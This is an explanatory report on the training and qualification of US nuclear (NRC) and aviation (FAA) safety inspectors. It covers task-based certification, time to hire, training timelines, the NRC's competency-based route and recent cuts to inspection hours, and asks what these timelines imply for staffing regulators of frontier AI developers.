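# How long it takes to train a nuclear, aviation or safeguards inspector, and what that implies for frontier AI

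## What it means for an inspector to be qualified

Technical inspectors check, for a government or an international body, whether organisations doing hazardous or sensitive work follow the rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants. Aviation safety inspectors at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certify and monitor airlines, pilots, repair stations and manufacturers. Safeguards inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each agency trains recruits before letting them inspect alone. Qualification is the agency's formal decision, made after this training, that a particular person may carry out a particular kind of inspection.

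How long it takes to train an inspector now matters for AI because governments have begun to regulate frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A licensing or inspection law does little until someone is qualified to inspect. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, and Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, both treat technically expert public staff as necessary for success. Some people who want AI development slowed want this partly to give governments time to prepare, and the time governments need depends in part on how long it takes to train inspectors.

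### One inspection from start to finish

A partial walkdown is one of a resident inspector's most routine tasks. Safety systems at a nuclear plant have redundant copies, called trains. In a partial walkdown, the inspector follows part of one train through the building and checks that its valves, switches and breakers are in the right position. The NRC's *Equipment Alignment* (2026) allots seven hours to each one and sets a minimum of eight a year at most sites.

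Seven hours covers very little of a plant, so the choice of system matters. The NRC wants inspectors to check where a fault would do the most harm given what the plant is doing that week. If one emergency diesel generator is out for repair, the equipment that depends on the remaining one is a good candidate. Other good candidates are a system that workers have just put back together after maintenance, or one that the plant may need in an approaching storm. Sometimes the inspector should check the electrical bus that powers a backup system rather than the backup itself, because the bus may be the weak point. To choose well, the inspector must already have been following the plant's daily meetings, operator logs and problem reports.

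Next the inspector works out how the equipment should be set up, using piping drawings, valve and breaker lists, emergency procedures and the log of equipment that workers have tagged out of service. The inspector then starts the walk-through, checking whether valves are in position, locked where they should be and free of significant leaks. The inspector also checks whether the equipment has power, lubrication and cooling, and whether anyone has left tools or debris where they could get in the way.

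Suppose, as an invented example, that an inspector finds a valve on a cooling line open, as the drawing requires, but without the lock that the plant's own rules call for. The NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026) calls this kind of factual detail an observation. The inspector then has to find the right person, perhaps the shift supervisor or the engineer responsible for the system, and ask whether someone removed the lock for a job that is still going on, whether the plant had already recorded the problem, and whether the cooling train could have worked throughout.

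If the answers leave a possible effect on safety, the observation becomes an issue of concern. The inspector then asks whether there was a performance deficiency, meaning that the plant failed to meet a regulatory requirement or one of its own standards and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. A deficiency that is more than minor counts as a finding, which the NRC grades by colour from Green, for very low safety significance, through White and Yellow to Red. The missing lock would probably be minor, because the valve was open and water would have flowed. If the valve had been shut, the same steps could have led to a much worse colour. Breaking a legally binding requirement is also a violation, which the plant must correct however small it is.

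Inspectors also need to recognize when a question isn't worth pursuing. If the rules are unclear, settling the question would take a lot of staff time, and the answer could be no worse than Green, the NRC may drop the matter. It expects inspectors to warn their managers early about such issues.

Finally, inspectors have to write up what they find. At the Peach Bottom plant in 2024, they reported a Green finding because the plant had not removed scaffolding after a refuelling outage, and the NRC classed the underlying weakness as one of work management. Inspectors also present their results to the plant face to face. According to the cover letter to the NRC's *Susquehanna Steam Electric Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), inspectors discussed the results of an inspection that ended on December 31, 2025 with the plant manager on February 2, and the report, with a single Green finding, followed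 a week later.

### Why agencies certify people for named tasks

A good engineer could do the walkthrough in that inspection fairly soon. But an inspector also has to choose the system, question a shift supervisor and make a case for a deficiency that will stand up to the plant's objections, and a degree is weak evidence that someone can do any of these. Agencies therefore break the job into tasks and certify people on each one.

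The inventory of tasks comes from a job task analysis, which the FAA's *Flight Standards Service National Training Program* defines as a complete list of what the job consists of. To identify the essential tasks for its resident inspectors, the NRC convened two focus groups of high-performing senior inspectors and recently qualified ones. The result is the NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025). Under the journal, a trainee learning to handle deficiencies, for example, talks through five to eight issues and writes up two to four more for practice. The trainee also has to defuse a contentious conversation with plant staff. A mentor, an experienced inspector who teaches the trainee, watches each performance, records "met standards" or "not ready yet", and gives the reasons.

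One paragraph of the FAA's inspector handbook would have let an inspector test pilots for a type rating, the licence to fly a particular model of aircraft, after completing only a course. The FAA closed this gap with a temporary notice, *Aviation Safety Inspector Training to Conduct a Practical Test* (2019), because a course alone would not have required the inspector's manager to confirm competence. Under the notice, an inspector goes through three levels for each task: understanding it, observing it and demonstrating it. Inspectors with the right background can get credit for the first two levels, but all must complete the demonstration.

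Certifying inspectors by task makes their qualifications harder to transfer. The NRC has more than a dozen classifications of reactor inspector and related specialist, from fire protection to cybersecurity, and an inspector who moves permanently from one to another must complete further requirements. But certifying by task also lets trainees do some useful work before they have learned everything.

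### The usual sequence of training

Training generally has four parts: self-study of regulations, procedures and basic plant or aircraft design; classroom courses; on-the-job training, in which the recruit practises real inspection tasks beside an experienced inspector; and a final examination. The parts overlap a lot. The NRC's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023) describes the agency's longer-standing route, in which self-study and on-the-job activities can begin on the recruit's first day and the more advanced courses run alongside further practice.

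That route ends with an examination by a qualification board, a panel of at least three managers and inspectors who question the trainee for about two hours. The NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) asks boards to keep technical questions few, avoid long tests of recall, and use scenarios that show how a trainee would apply their knowledge. A newer route for resident inspectors puts even less emphasis on recall. It has only a handful of compulsory courses, and trainees get the final scenarios 30 to 45 days ahead so they can prepare a response to each. At the FAA, a manager's approval of the last level of on-the-job training for a task takes the place of an examination.

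Agencies can shorten some of this training through equivalency credit, which exempts recruits from part of it on the basis of earlier work or study. The NRC encourages supervisors to grant this credit wherever they can justify it. On-the-job training is harder to shorten because it takes up mentors' time. The NRC expects its regional offices to supply enough mentors and to release them from their own inspections, so each trainee leaves experienced inspectors less time for inspections.

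### Limited and full qualification

Most recruits first receive a limited qualification, which allows them to do some inspection tasks before they finish training, usually under close supervision. The NRC calls this basic certification. The trainee's supervisor grants it and can then assign the trainee some procedures, or small parts of several.

A fully qualified inspector may do the whole range of an inspector's work independently, with only routine supervision. At the NRC, a regional administrator or another senior manager decides whether to grant full qualification, based on the examining panel's recommendation.

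The line between the two is less sharp than the definitions suggest, because an inspector may be able to work alone on some tasks but not others. The NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025) describes the newer route, in which trainees at the basic level tour the control room and choose inspection targets on their own but still need supervision to process a violation. An FAA inspector may likewise work unsupervised on one task and not yet on the next.

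### Where the clock starts and stops

Statements about how long it takes to qualify an inspector can differ by years without anyone being wrong, because people measure between different points. Five of these points matter:

- the day the agency posts the vacancy;
- the recruit's first day at work;
- the first supervised inspection, meaning the first that the recruit carries out with a mentor watching (going along to look doesn't count);
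- limited qualification;
- full qualification.

Time to hire is the period before an inspector's first day. It covers advertising, selection and any background checks, though agencies don't all start or stop counting at the same point. Later, a safeguards inspector must be accepted by a state, a step called designation, before inspecting there.

Take an invented recruit, Ana, with invented dates.

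| Event | Months since the vacancy was posted | Months since Ana's first day |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancy posted | 0 | – |
| First day at work | 9 | 0 |
| First supervised inspection | 12 | 3 |
| Limited qualification | 19 | 10 |
| Full qualification | 36 | 27 |

An official who wants to show that the agency moves fast can truthfully say that Ana was inspecting within three months. Her supervisor, who cares about when she can take some work off colleagues, would say ten months. The person who drew up the budget and asked for the post waited three years for an inspector who could do the whole job alone, or 27 months if recruitment is left out.

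New staff can be on site in about three months if experienced people go with them. For a law that relies on inspectors working independently, 36 months is a better estimate. An agency starting from nothing would also have to write the training programme and find the mentors.

### The years before the vacancy

Even the 36 months exclude what Ana did before she applied. According to an FAA order on transfers between specialties, applicants for every aviation safety inspector post must meet a specialised experience requirement. The federal *Qualification Standards for General Schedule Positions*, in a copy archived in 2009, require knowledge and skill in operating, maintaining or manufacturing aircraft, which take longer to acquire than a few weeks of orientation.

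The NRC is more flexible. Some of its resident inspectors served in the US Navy's nuclear programme and others worked in the nuclear industry, but it also recruits some straight from college. WGLT's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission resident inspectors keep an eye on Clinton plant* reports that one of the two inspectors at the Clinton plant in Illinois had served on nuclear submarines and then operated a nuclear plant, while the other had spent about five years at commercial shipyards.

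Equivalency credit for earlier experience also distorts official training times by shortening them. Suppose the NRC hires Ana after six years as a plant operator and Ben straight from university. Ana reaches full qualification 27 months after her first day at the agency, and Ben takes 33. Ben's official training time is six months longer than Ana's, although he qualified 33 months into his career and she qualified 99 months into hers.

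I would not conclude that an agency should always add those years to its estimate.

An agency that can hire people with the right background doesn't have to wait for them to gain experience, but it pays for that experience in salary, often in competition with the companies it inspects. If too few such people exist, training takes longer, and the agency has to start it earlier or accept recruits like Ben.

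## Resident inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC puts former plant operators and new graduates through the same programme, set out in Inspection Manual Chapter 1245. In June 2025 the agency revised the chapter to add a competency-based route to qualification for resident inspectors, which it wants most future residents to take. They can also follow the older route, which other reactor inspectors still use. Trainees on either route must finish within 24 months. The NRC doesn't specify when the 24 months begin, but the natural reading is the first day in the job.

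### The older route

On the older route, a trainee works through three qualification journals, which are lists of courses, reading and practical exercises, with a signature required for each item. The first, Appendix A of the chapter, is the same for everyone and covers the legal basis for the NRC's authority and how the agency regulates. The journal the NRC (2023) used before the revision also had exercises in inspecting and in writing up findings. Trainees who complete Appendix A get basic certification.

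Appendix B covers general skills that every kind of inspector needs, such as working in an inspection team. Appendix C has a separate journal for each speciality. Future residents on this route complete the journal for operations inspectors, which includes courses on the make of reactor at the plant where they will work.

The older route relies heavily on these courses. Most of the written exams have a pass mark of 70 percent, and trainees who fail can study the material they got wrong and try again. Trainees take the courses in a fixed order, and a supervisor who wants a trainee to take one early has to ask headquarters for permission.

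The last step is the two-hour qualification board, and the NRC recommends a mock board beforehand. Successful candidates may still have a few points to look up, and a panel member checks their answers before the recommendation goes forward. Candidates with a more serious weakness get time to correct it and then face a second board. The panel can also advise against another attempt.

### The competency-based route

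For residents, Appendix C17 replaces all three journals with tasks that a mentor assesses one by one. The NRC sets no fixed amount of practice. Trainees ask to be assessed when they think they can do the task alone. If the verdict is "not ready yet" rather than "met standards", they practise more and ask again.

Only four courses are compulsory: a self-study course on getting access to a nuclear site, the full series on one type of reactor, a workshop on finding the root causes of incidents, and an introduction to probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate how likely a chain of failures is to damage the reactor core. The reactor series is probably the longest. Supervisors can require further courses if they see a gap in a trainee's knowledge.

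The Fundamental phase should take a few weeks and prepares recruits to enter a plant. They collect a hard hat, safety shoes and a dosimeter, which measures radiation exposure. They also train as radiation workers and meet the plant's own requirements for walking around without an escort. Some tasks have little to do with engineering. In one, a mentor or colleague pretends to report something improper at a plant, and the recruit has to recognise the report as an allegation, write down the details and judge how urgent it is. Recruits also practise referring journalists' questions to the public affairs officer.

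Supervised inspection starts in the Basic phase, which should take several months. Trainees first accompany a qualified inspector on a routine inspection and discuss it. They then carry out inspections under two or three different procedures while a qualified inspector watches.

In this phase trainees also learn a resident's daily round of meetings, logs and problem reports, and they check how fast the reactor's cooling system is leaking from unidentified sources. When something looks odd, they have to work out a good question to ask and who at the plant should answer it. They write up a finding and practise presenting results at an exit meeting with plant managers.

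The phase ends with a site readiness assessment. The trainee's branch chief, or a qualified stand-in, watches the trainee lead a tour of the plant, prepare and carry out an inspection, and plan how to follow up possible problems. The assessor may ask about any part of the job but should base the verdict on what the trainee does. One standard is whether the trainee is persistent enough in getting contact details from someone who makes an allegation, while protecting that person's identity.

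Trainees who pass can move to a plant as apprentices. They do the everyday work of a resident while the senior resident inspector teaches them the harder parts. Apprentices learn to judge whether a degraded piece of safety equipment could still do its job, and whether the same fault could disable its backup. They estimate the risk of planned maintenance with the NRC's tools and compare the result with the plant's estimate. They must also be able to speak at a public meeting and show important visitors around.

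Refuelling outages are hard to fit into an apprentice's training because US reactors usually refuel every 18 months to two years. Some areas of the plant are accessible only during an outage. The journal lists 14 outage activities, from watching workers move fuel to walking through the containment building before restart. Apprentices do as many as is practical and agree with the senior resident and branch chief on which ones are required. If all 14 were compulsory, an apprentice who had just missed an outage might have to wait more than a year for the next one or find another plant.

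The final practical assessment takes two to three hours, which candidates can spread over several days. In one part, candidates decide how to classify an issue and then explain how their answer would change as the assessors alter the facts. In another, they respond to a simulated emergency by going to the control room, working out what is happening, phoning the NRC's headquarters operations officer and checking whether the plant has classified the emergency correctly. The rest covers allegations and ethics, including what to do about misconduct by an NRC colleague. Each assessor writes down a verdict before the panel discusses the candidate. Candidates who aren't ready repeat only the parts they need to, but after a second unsuccessful attempt the matter goes to human resources.

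### What a trainee may do alone

| Stage completed | Time the NRC expects it to take | What the trainee may do alone | What still needs supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | A few weeks | Enter a plant and tour it | All inspection |
| Basic, including site readiness | Several months | Follow the plant's daily status, tour the control room, enter radiation-controlled and security areas, respond to events, choose what to inspect, and carry out the procedures a supervisor allows | Handling allegations, findings and violations, and following up events |
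| Apprentice, including the final assessment | No separate figure, but the whole programme has a 24-month limit | All of a resident inspector's work | Only routine oversight |

The rules for the middle stage of training are loose. The NRC defines basic-level inspectors as doing limited work under detailed supervision, but it also describes trainees who have passed the site readiness assessment as available for independent inspection. According to the NRC's overview, each trainee's supervisor and mentor decide the scope of this work, so two apprentices at the same stage may have different amounts of freedom. During the Apprentice phase, trainees work up to carrying out inspection procedures and processing violations with minimal supervision.

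For planning, I'd assume that new apprentices can cover a plant's daily routine alone but need someone more senior available when they find something wrong.

### How much time the new route saves

The NRC piloted the competency-based route before adopting it. At the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2025), Jeff Griffis, a branch chief in the agency's training division, told the commissioners that the pilot had cut the average time to basic qualification by 24 percent, or about 1.7 months. Those figures imply that the average fell from about 7.1 months (1.7 ÷ 0.24) to about 5.4. Because Griffis rounded both figures, the old average could have been from about 6.7 to 7.4 months and the new one from about 5.1 to 5.7.

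Griffis attributed the gain to trainees spending more time in plants and on the job. That is plausible, but he didn't say how many trainees took part, and in a small group a few fast learners could produce a difference of this size. He also said the new route is especially quick for people who come from other NRC posts or from industry, so the result depends partly on whether the pilot and comparison groups had similar backgrounds.

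More importantly, Griffis gave no figure for full qualification. Trainees could reach the basic level sooner but then spend longer as apprentices, because the harder material comes in that phase. The only official figure for full qualification is still the 24-month limit, which is a maximum, not an average.

The NRC may get better data on training times. Until June 2025 it had no complete inventory of staff qualifications, a weakness that is part of the background to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025). At the June briefing Angela Randall, a senior management analyst, said a new central tracking system would let the agency measure how long staff take to become proficient. Twenty new residents had enrolled on the competency-based route by then. If they keep to the limit, they should all have qualified by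 June 2027.

### Shortcuts and their limits

The first shortcut is equivalency credit. A trainee's branch chief can grant it but must record the reasons, and the division director can ask the trainee to show the knowledge in an exam.

On the competency-based route, nobody can get credit for the root cause workshop or the risk assessment course, so even someone who has operated a reactor for 20 years has to attend both. This is because the training that inspectors take after qualifying builds on them. But credit matters less on this route, because most of the requirements are practical, and a former operator can save time by asking for assessments early.

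The second shortcut is the test-out exam, which staff can take instead of an online course. By June 2025 the NRC had added these exams to 23 courses. The largest saving that Griffis mentioned was for Power Plant Engineering, where a two-hour exam can replace a 72-hour course. That saves up to 70 hours, or nearly nine working days, a small part of a programme that can last two years. Trainees still have to show what they know at the final board or practical assessment. Test-out exams probably help most on the older route, since the newer one has few compulsory courses.

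The NRC can also use technical experts who have never qualified as inspectors, as long as a fully qualified inspector guides them. This lets the agency draw on a metallurgist's knowledge, for example, without first training the metallurgist for months. It adds little inspection capacity, though, because each expert needs a qualified inspector's guidance. A new inspectorate, for AI or anything else, would at first have no qualified inspectors to guide these experts.

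None of these shortcuts saves mentors much time. The NRC expects mentors to travel to plants with trainees, partly to keep the trainees from getting in the way of normal operations. An office can therefore take on only as many recruits as its experienced inspectors can accompany.

### Specialists take longer

Some inspection work takes much longer to learn. In-service inspectors check how plants examine welds, steam generator tubes and other parts that hold in radioactive material. Mohammed Shuaibi, deputy head of the NRC's Region III office, said at the June 2025 briefing that their specialised training often takes years.

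The NRC was short of these inspectors, so Region III proposed splitting the training into two tiers. The first would cover general examinations, welding and boric acid corrosion. The second would cover harder subjects such as steam generator tubes and the places where equipment passes through the head of the reactor vessel. An inspector could start on the simpler inspections after the first tier.

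The split would make more people available sooner, but it wouldn't make the second tier faster to learn. An agency that needs steam generator specialists still has to plan years ahead.

The NRC gives fully qualified inspectors who change speciality up to two years to meet the new requirements. They don't have to repeat training that the two specialities share or go before a second board.

### Recruitment and departures

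These training times don't include recruitment. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024) measures time to hire from the day the agency identifies a need to the new employee's first day. The federal target is 80 days. According to NRC staff, the agency took an average of 159 days in 2023 and 137 in 2024.

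The inspector general put the NRC's average time to hire in the 2023 fiscal year at 148 days, compared with 101 for the rest of the federal government. That ranked the NRC 23rd out of 24 agencies of similar size. These averages are not very reliable, because the agency's records did not include a time to hire for nearly 35 percent of the people it recruited from outside that year.

The inspector general blamed a cumbersome process and a lack of support staff. By June 2025 the NRC had abolished the panels that rated applicants, which had taken weeks, and was simplifying its security clearances. Jennifer Golder, the chief human capital officer, was confident of reaching 80 days that year. She pointed out that the agency had recently filled five of seven vacancies for senior residents, making offers in under 45 days. But the 45 days don't include the time between an offer and the first day at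 work, and senior posts probably attract people who already work for the NRC.

Hiring at the NRC took about four and a half months on average in 2024, and reaching the basic level takes another 5.4 months on the pilot's figures. The NRC would therefore have a new resident who can do routine work roughly ten months after identifying the need. Full qualification could take up to 28 or 29 months from the same point. The hiring figure covers every kind of job at the agency, so hiring a resident may take more or less time.

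The NRC also has to replace the people who leave. It lost 199 employees, or 7.4 percent of staff, in fiscal year 2023. It hired 281 people from outside that year, short of its goal of 400. In June 2025 Golder projected that 291 people, or about 10.8 percent, would leave that fiscal year. The NRC was under a hiring freeze and had hired only 105 people since the year began.

Those numbers cover the whole agency, and the NRC seems to have protected its resident programme. Two of the three vacancies it had advertised under the freeze were for senior residents and for trainees preparing to become residents. Still, when an experienced inspector leaves, the agency also loses a possible mentor.

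The NRC tries to train residents before it needs them by keeping a development pool, whose members can work towards qualification before a post opens at a plant. Under the NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2025), regional offices report each pool member's progress, how long any plant has gone without a permanent resident, and what temporary cover cost. If the pool is large enough, a post doesn't have to stay vacant for the two years it takes to train a resident. But the agency has to pay for people before it has posts for them, which is hard to justify when budgets are tight.

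### Longer tours and a wider pool of applicants

The NRC limits how long a resident can stay at one plant so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they inspect. The limit had long been seven years, but in September 2025 the commissioners raised it to ten because the agency was still struggling to fill resident posts (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2025).

If every resident stayed to the limit, one post in seven would need a new resident each year under the old rule and one in ten under the new rule, a 30 percent drop. The real drop will be smaller because some residents leave earlier for promotion or other jobs. Longer tours should also save some training, since a resident who moves to a plant with a different type of reactor has to learn the new type.

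The drawback is that an inspector has three more years in which they may come to adopt the plant operator's point of view. The commissioners asked for a later assessment of how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not of whether inspectors who stay longer report fewer problems. That would be harder to measure but seems at least as important.

The same decision opened the job to more people. Resident posts had been in the federal engineering series, which normally requires an engineering degree or a mix of college courses, experience and sometimes a test. At the June briefing, Commissioner Matthew Marzano had relayed complaints that people with experience in the Navy's nuclear programme were starting at lower grades because they hadn't earned a degree first. The NRC will now also consider applicants from the general physical sciences series and count equivalent experience regardless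 of when they gained it. Residents finishing a tour can normally telework full-time for up to three years, which spares them a move.

The commissioners left the training programme itself unchanged. Veterans of the Navy programme may finish the plant tasks quickly, but they will probably need as much practice as anyone else at writing up violations and handling allegations.

### Fewer inspection hours from 2026

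The next change was to the work that residents train for. In the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the agency's staff proposed cutting the standard inspection hours at a typical two-reactor plant from 2,018 to 1,245 a year, or 38 percent. They argued that plants had become safer, citing a fall of about 60 percent since 2000 in the yearly number of accident precursors (events or faults that bring a reactor closer to core damage). The agency was also under political pressure, as Congress had directed it in 2024 to make inspections more efficient and a 2025 executive order had directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens.

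The commissioners approved the plan with some changes in March 2026, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The staff had proposed holding the main engineering inspection, which takes 175 hours, every year, but the commissioners chose every three years. That removes roughly another 117 hours a year. The commissioners also kept a team inspection that the staff had wanted to drop, which adds some hours back.

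The number of residents should not fall. The staff's plan assumes at least two at every operating plant, the same minimum as in the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). Residents' standard workload falls by a net 232 hours a year, and the staff proposed to fill part of that time with work that specialists from the regional offices used to do. Residents would spend 40 to 80 hours a year on engineering inspections and about 60 on emergency preparedness, security and other areas. That would leave about 90 to 130 hours for extra inspections and covering for absent colleagues. Since the engineering inspection will now happen only every three years, residents will probably have more spare time than the staff expected.

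Regional inspectors are more exposed to the cuts. The staff acknowledged that the cuts could significantly affect regional staffing and promised to review the regional structure within 90 days of approval. The commissioners also want regional inspectors to learn licensing work, as the agency moves resources from oversight to licensing.

Cutting inspection hours doesn't shorten training proportionally, because residents who take over specialists' inspections need to learn how to do them. The commissioners ordered initial and refresher training for this where needed. Appendix C17 predates the decision, and if the NRC adds these subjects to it, the competency-based route could save less time.

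Trainees may also get fewer chances to practise. The staff listed the loss of large, mixed inspection teams as a drawback of their plan, because inspectors pass on knowledge in those teams. There will also be fewer inspections for trainees to join.

Qualified inspectors will need more training too. In 2013 the NRC's regional offices differed widely in how many Green findings they recorded, partly because inspectors disagreed about when a problem was more than minor. The agency gave inspectors guidance and training in 2015, and the regions became more consistent. But it gave the training only once, and its staff now say the effect is fading as new inspectors replace those who leave. The commissioners have ordered a regular refresher programme for all regional inspectors.

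They also approved a stricter test for what counts as more than minor. In most areas a problem must now have had an actual effect, such as disabling a safety system, whereas previously a possible effect could be enough. The new test should be easier to teach because it leaves less to judgement, but inspectors who qualified under the old one will have to learn it. The staff aim to finish reviewing the changes' effectiveness by December 2028.

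## Aviation safety inspectors at the US Federal Aviation Administration

The FAA relies more than the NRC does on what inspectors learned in earlier jobs. Its aviation safety staff are 46 on average when hired, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* for the 2026 fiscal year. Most recruits already know how to fly, repair or build aircraft, so the agency's training mainly teaches them to be regulators.

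### What the FAA requires before it hires

The general requirements are modest. Under the federal *Operating Manual* on qualification standards, in a copy archived in 2009, an applicant needs a high school diploma, a driver's licence, fluent English and no more than two separate incidents involving aviation violations in the past five years. The requirements for specialised experience are harder to meet and differ by specialty. *Aviation Safety* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the requirements for the main specialties.

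| Specialty | What the inspector oversees | What the recruit must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Pilots, their training and flight procedures | Pilot licences for particular makes and models of aircraft |
| Maintenance | Mechanics, repair stations and maintenance programmes | Certificates to repair airframes and engines |
| Avionics | Aircraft electronics and the technicians who service them | Extensive experience of servicing radar and other electrical systems |
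| Manufacturing | Factories that build aircraft and parts | Experience and knowledge of industrial technologies |
| Cabin safety | Emergency equipment and other safety requirements in the cabin | Extensive experience of cabin safety procedures |

The FAA certifies pilots and mechanics, so recruits for operations and maintenance inspector jobs have usually passed the agency's own technical tests years before they apply.

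In April 2024 the FAA created the post of flight oversight inspector, which has looser flying requirements. Operations inspectors normally need at least a second-class medical certificate, as commercial pilots do, although most inspection tasks don't require one. Under the FAA's *Reissuance of Aviation Safety Inspector Flight Oversight Positions Notice* (2025), flight oversight inspectors don't need the certificate, and experience with aircraft operators can substitute for recent flight hours. Applicants who want to oversee general aviation, which is most civil flying outside the airlines, must still have given at least 200 hours of flight instruction in an aircraft or approved simulator. The FAA bars flight oversight inspectors from any seat with access to the flight controls. The new post lets the agency recruit experienced pilots who can no longer pass the medical.

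The FAA competes with airlines for inspector candidates. It fell 4 to 6 percent short of its inspector staffing targets from 2017 through 2019, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020), and had particular trouble finding operations inspectors because pilots were scarce. In December 2018 the agency began making on-the-spot job offers to operations applicants, for instance at recruitment events. Over the next 17 months it hired 54 more operations inspectors than in the previous 16 months.

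Some posts still stay empty for a long time. The FAA counts a post as hard to fill if filling it takes more than six months after the agency identifies and approves the vacancy. It offers some operations recruits $25,000 to take such posts if they agree to stay for three years. Recruits who receive its $10,000 relocation payments agree to stay for only one year, so their commitment can end just as they start to be useful.

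### Courses in the first year

Initial technical training lasts from one to 15 weeks, depending on the specialty. Most inspectors work for the Flight Standards Service, which oversees airlines, pilots and repair stations. GAO reported that, as of 2020, the service required new inspectors to complete an average of about 168 hours of online courses and 448 hours of classroom training in their first 12 months. The total of 616 hours is a little over 15 forty-hour weeks, which matches the top of the FAA's range.

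The Aircraft Certification Service, which oversees manufacturers, requires much less initial training. Its new inspectors and engineers took about 100 hours of introductory courses over 24 months, plus whatever training their jobs required.

Many of the courses are about regulatory work rather than aircraft. In an order on inspectors' credentials, the FAA (2013) listed courses on enforcement, accident investigation, professionalism, the agency's software and inspecting flights from the cockpit. Each specialty also has an "indoctrination" course that introduces its rules and procedures. Operations inspectors also get simulator training.

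The courses have become longer. According to GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1988), the initial programme at the FAA Academy in Oklahoma City then took 6.6 to 10 weeks. Officials estimated that only 1 to 5 percent of trainees failed, which is unsurprising because the agency had hired them for their experience.

### From watching a task to signing for it

Flight Standards inspectors also have to complete the three levels of on-the-job training for each task, such as checking how an airline refuels its aircraft.

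| Stage of on-the-job training | Who approves it | Credit for earlier experience | May the trainee do the task alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, understanding | A qualified trainer | Possible | No |
| Level 2, observation | A qualified trainer | Possible | No |
| Level 3, demonstration | A qualified trainer, then the trainee's front-line manager | Never | Yes, once the manager approves |

The FAA said in 2019 that an inspector must complete indoctrination, any specialty training or course the agency requires for a task, and all on-the-job training for that task before doing it without supervision. So a trainee can't sign for a task before completing level 3 of the on-the-job training, and the FAA has no general equivalent of the NRC's basic certification.

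The tasks can be narrow. Testing a pilot for a type rating is one task. Doing the same test as part of a Flight Standardization Board, which determines the training pilots need for a new aircraft type, is another, with its own on-the-job training. Air carrier operations inspectors don't learn how to conduct type-rating tests in their indoctrination course, so they have to learn this mostly through on-the-job training.

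Inspectors also need a credential, Form 110A, which shows that they are qualified for official duties. A manager checks their training records before issuing it, and they must have completed both the introductory courses and on-the-job training. Under the 2013 order, however, each inspector's manager or supervisor decided which on-the-job training the inspector's duties required. Two recruits hired on the same day could therefore get their credentials months apart because their managers required different training.

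Manufacturing inspectors don't go through the same stages. GAO reported in 2020 that the Aircraft Certification Service had no on-the-job training programme required of all its inspectors, although local managers could arrange training informally. Officials were considering a standard programme, partly because they had no good national data on the training inspectors were getting.

A 2002 FAA order made local supervisors responsible for running on-the-job training. They had to choose the tasks specific to their location, appoint instructors and make sure the instructors were trained and doing the job well. The FAA issued the current version of the order in December 2022 but restricts it to its internal network, so outsiders can't see whether these duties have changed.

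Local training lets inspectors learn on the operators they will oversee, but it also makes the pace depend on local events. For example, a trainee can't easily demonstrate how to certify a new airline in a district where nobody is starting one. NRC apprentices have a similar problem with refuelling outages.

### How long full qualification takes

The official figures measure different things.

| Figure | Starts at | Ends at | Source |
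|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 to 10 weeks | First Academy course | Last initial course | GAO, 1988 |
| 1 to 15 weeks | First technical course | Last initial course | FAA, 2026 fiscal year |
| Up to 12 months | First day in the job | Last introductory course in Flight Standards | GAO, 2020 |
| About 12 months, as a goal | First day in the job | Independent work | One Flight Standards district official, quoted by GAO in 2020 |

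These figures don't conflict, but only the last is about working independently, and it is one official's account of the training's goal. The FAA doesn't seem to publish a measured average time from an inspector's first day to full qualification. Its 2025 notice describes a standard progression from trainee to journeyman but gives no times.

Older figures suggest a year can be too short to train an inspector. According to the FAA, about 78 percent of its 1,926 inspectors were fully qualified at the end of fiscal year 1987, meaning they had finished both initial and on-the-job training. About 420 were not, but the FAA's regions had hired only 226 inspectors that year. Even if all 226 were still in training, nearly 200 others had been at the agency for more than a year without finishing.

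That calculation is rough, because GAO warned that the training data could not be matched to the staffing data. Many recruits at the time also had to wait months for a place at the Academy. Still, it is the closest of these figures to a measurement, and it suggests that many inspectors took between one and two years to train. For planning purposes, the 12-month figure assumes that courses and trainers are available on time.

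### What auditors found about the training

A change in how the FAA inspects prompted the 2005 GAO review. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in 1996, investigators found weaknesses in the FAA's inspections. The agency then began moving from spot checks, such as looking over an aircraft parked at a gate, to system safety, an approach in which inspectors analyse data to find where an airline's procedures are most likely to fail. Inspectors hired for their knowledge of aircraft now needed to learn auditing, data analysis and risk assessment.

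Congress wanted to know whether inspectors were keeping up with aircraft technology. GAO compared the FAA's management of training with a guide to good practice, analysed course records from 2002 through 2004, visited 7 of about 130 field locations and interviewed 16 outside experts. It also surveyed a random sample of the 3,000 front-line inspectors, chosen to represent the different types. Of those contacted, 79 percent gave usable answers. The margin of error was 4.6 percentage points, which implies roughly 390 replies.

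Only about half of inspectors said they had, to a great or very great extent, the technical knowledge their jobs needed. About a third were satisfied with their recent technical training, 28 percent thought they got the technical courses they asked for, and 23 percent thought technical training came in time for their current work.

According to FAA records, however, the agency had approved about 90 percent of requests for technical courses, and 77 percent of inspectors had completed at least half of the courses it considered essential. FAA officials said inspectors were unhappy because they had not accepted the move to system safety and wanted technical skills that mattered less under it.

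That may explain part of the gap between 28 and 90 percent, but there may be another cause. Inspectors and their supervisors meet each year to decide which courses to request. If a supervisor talks an inspector out of a course at that meeting, the inspector remembers a refusal that does not appear in the records.

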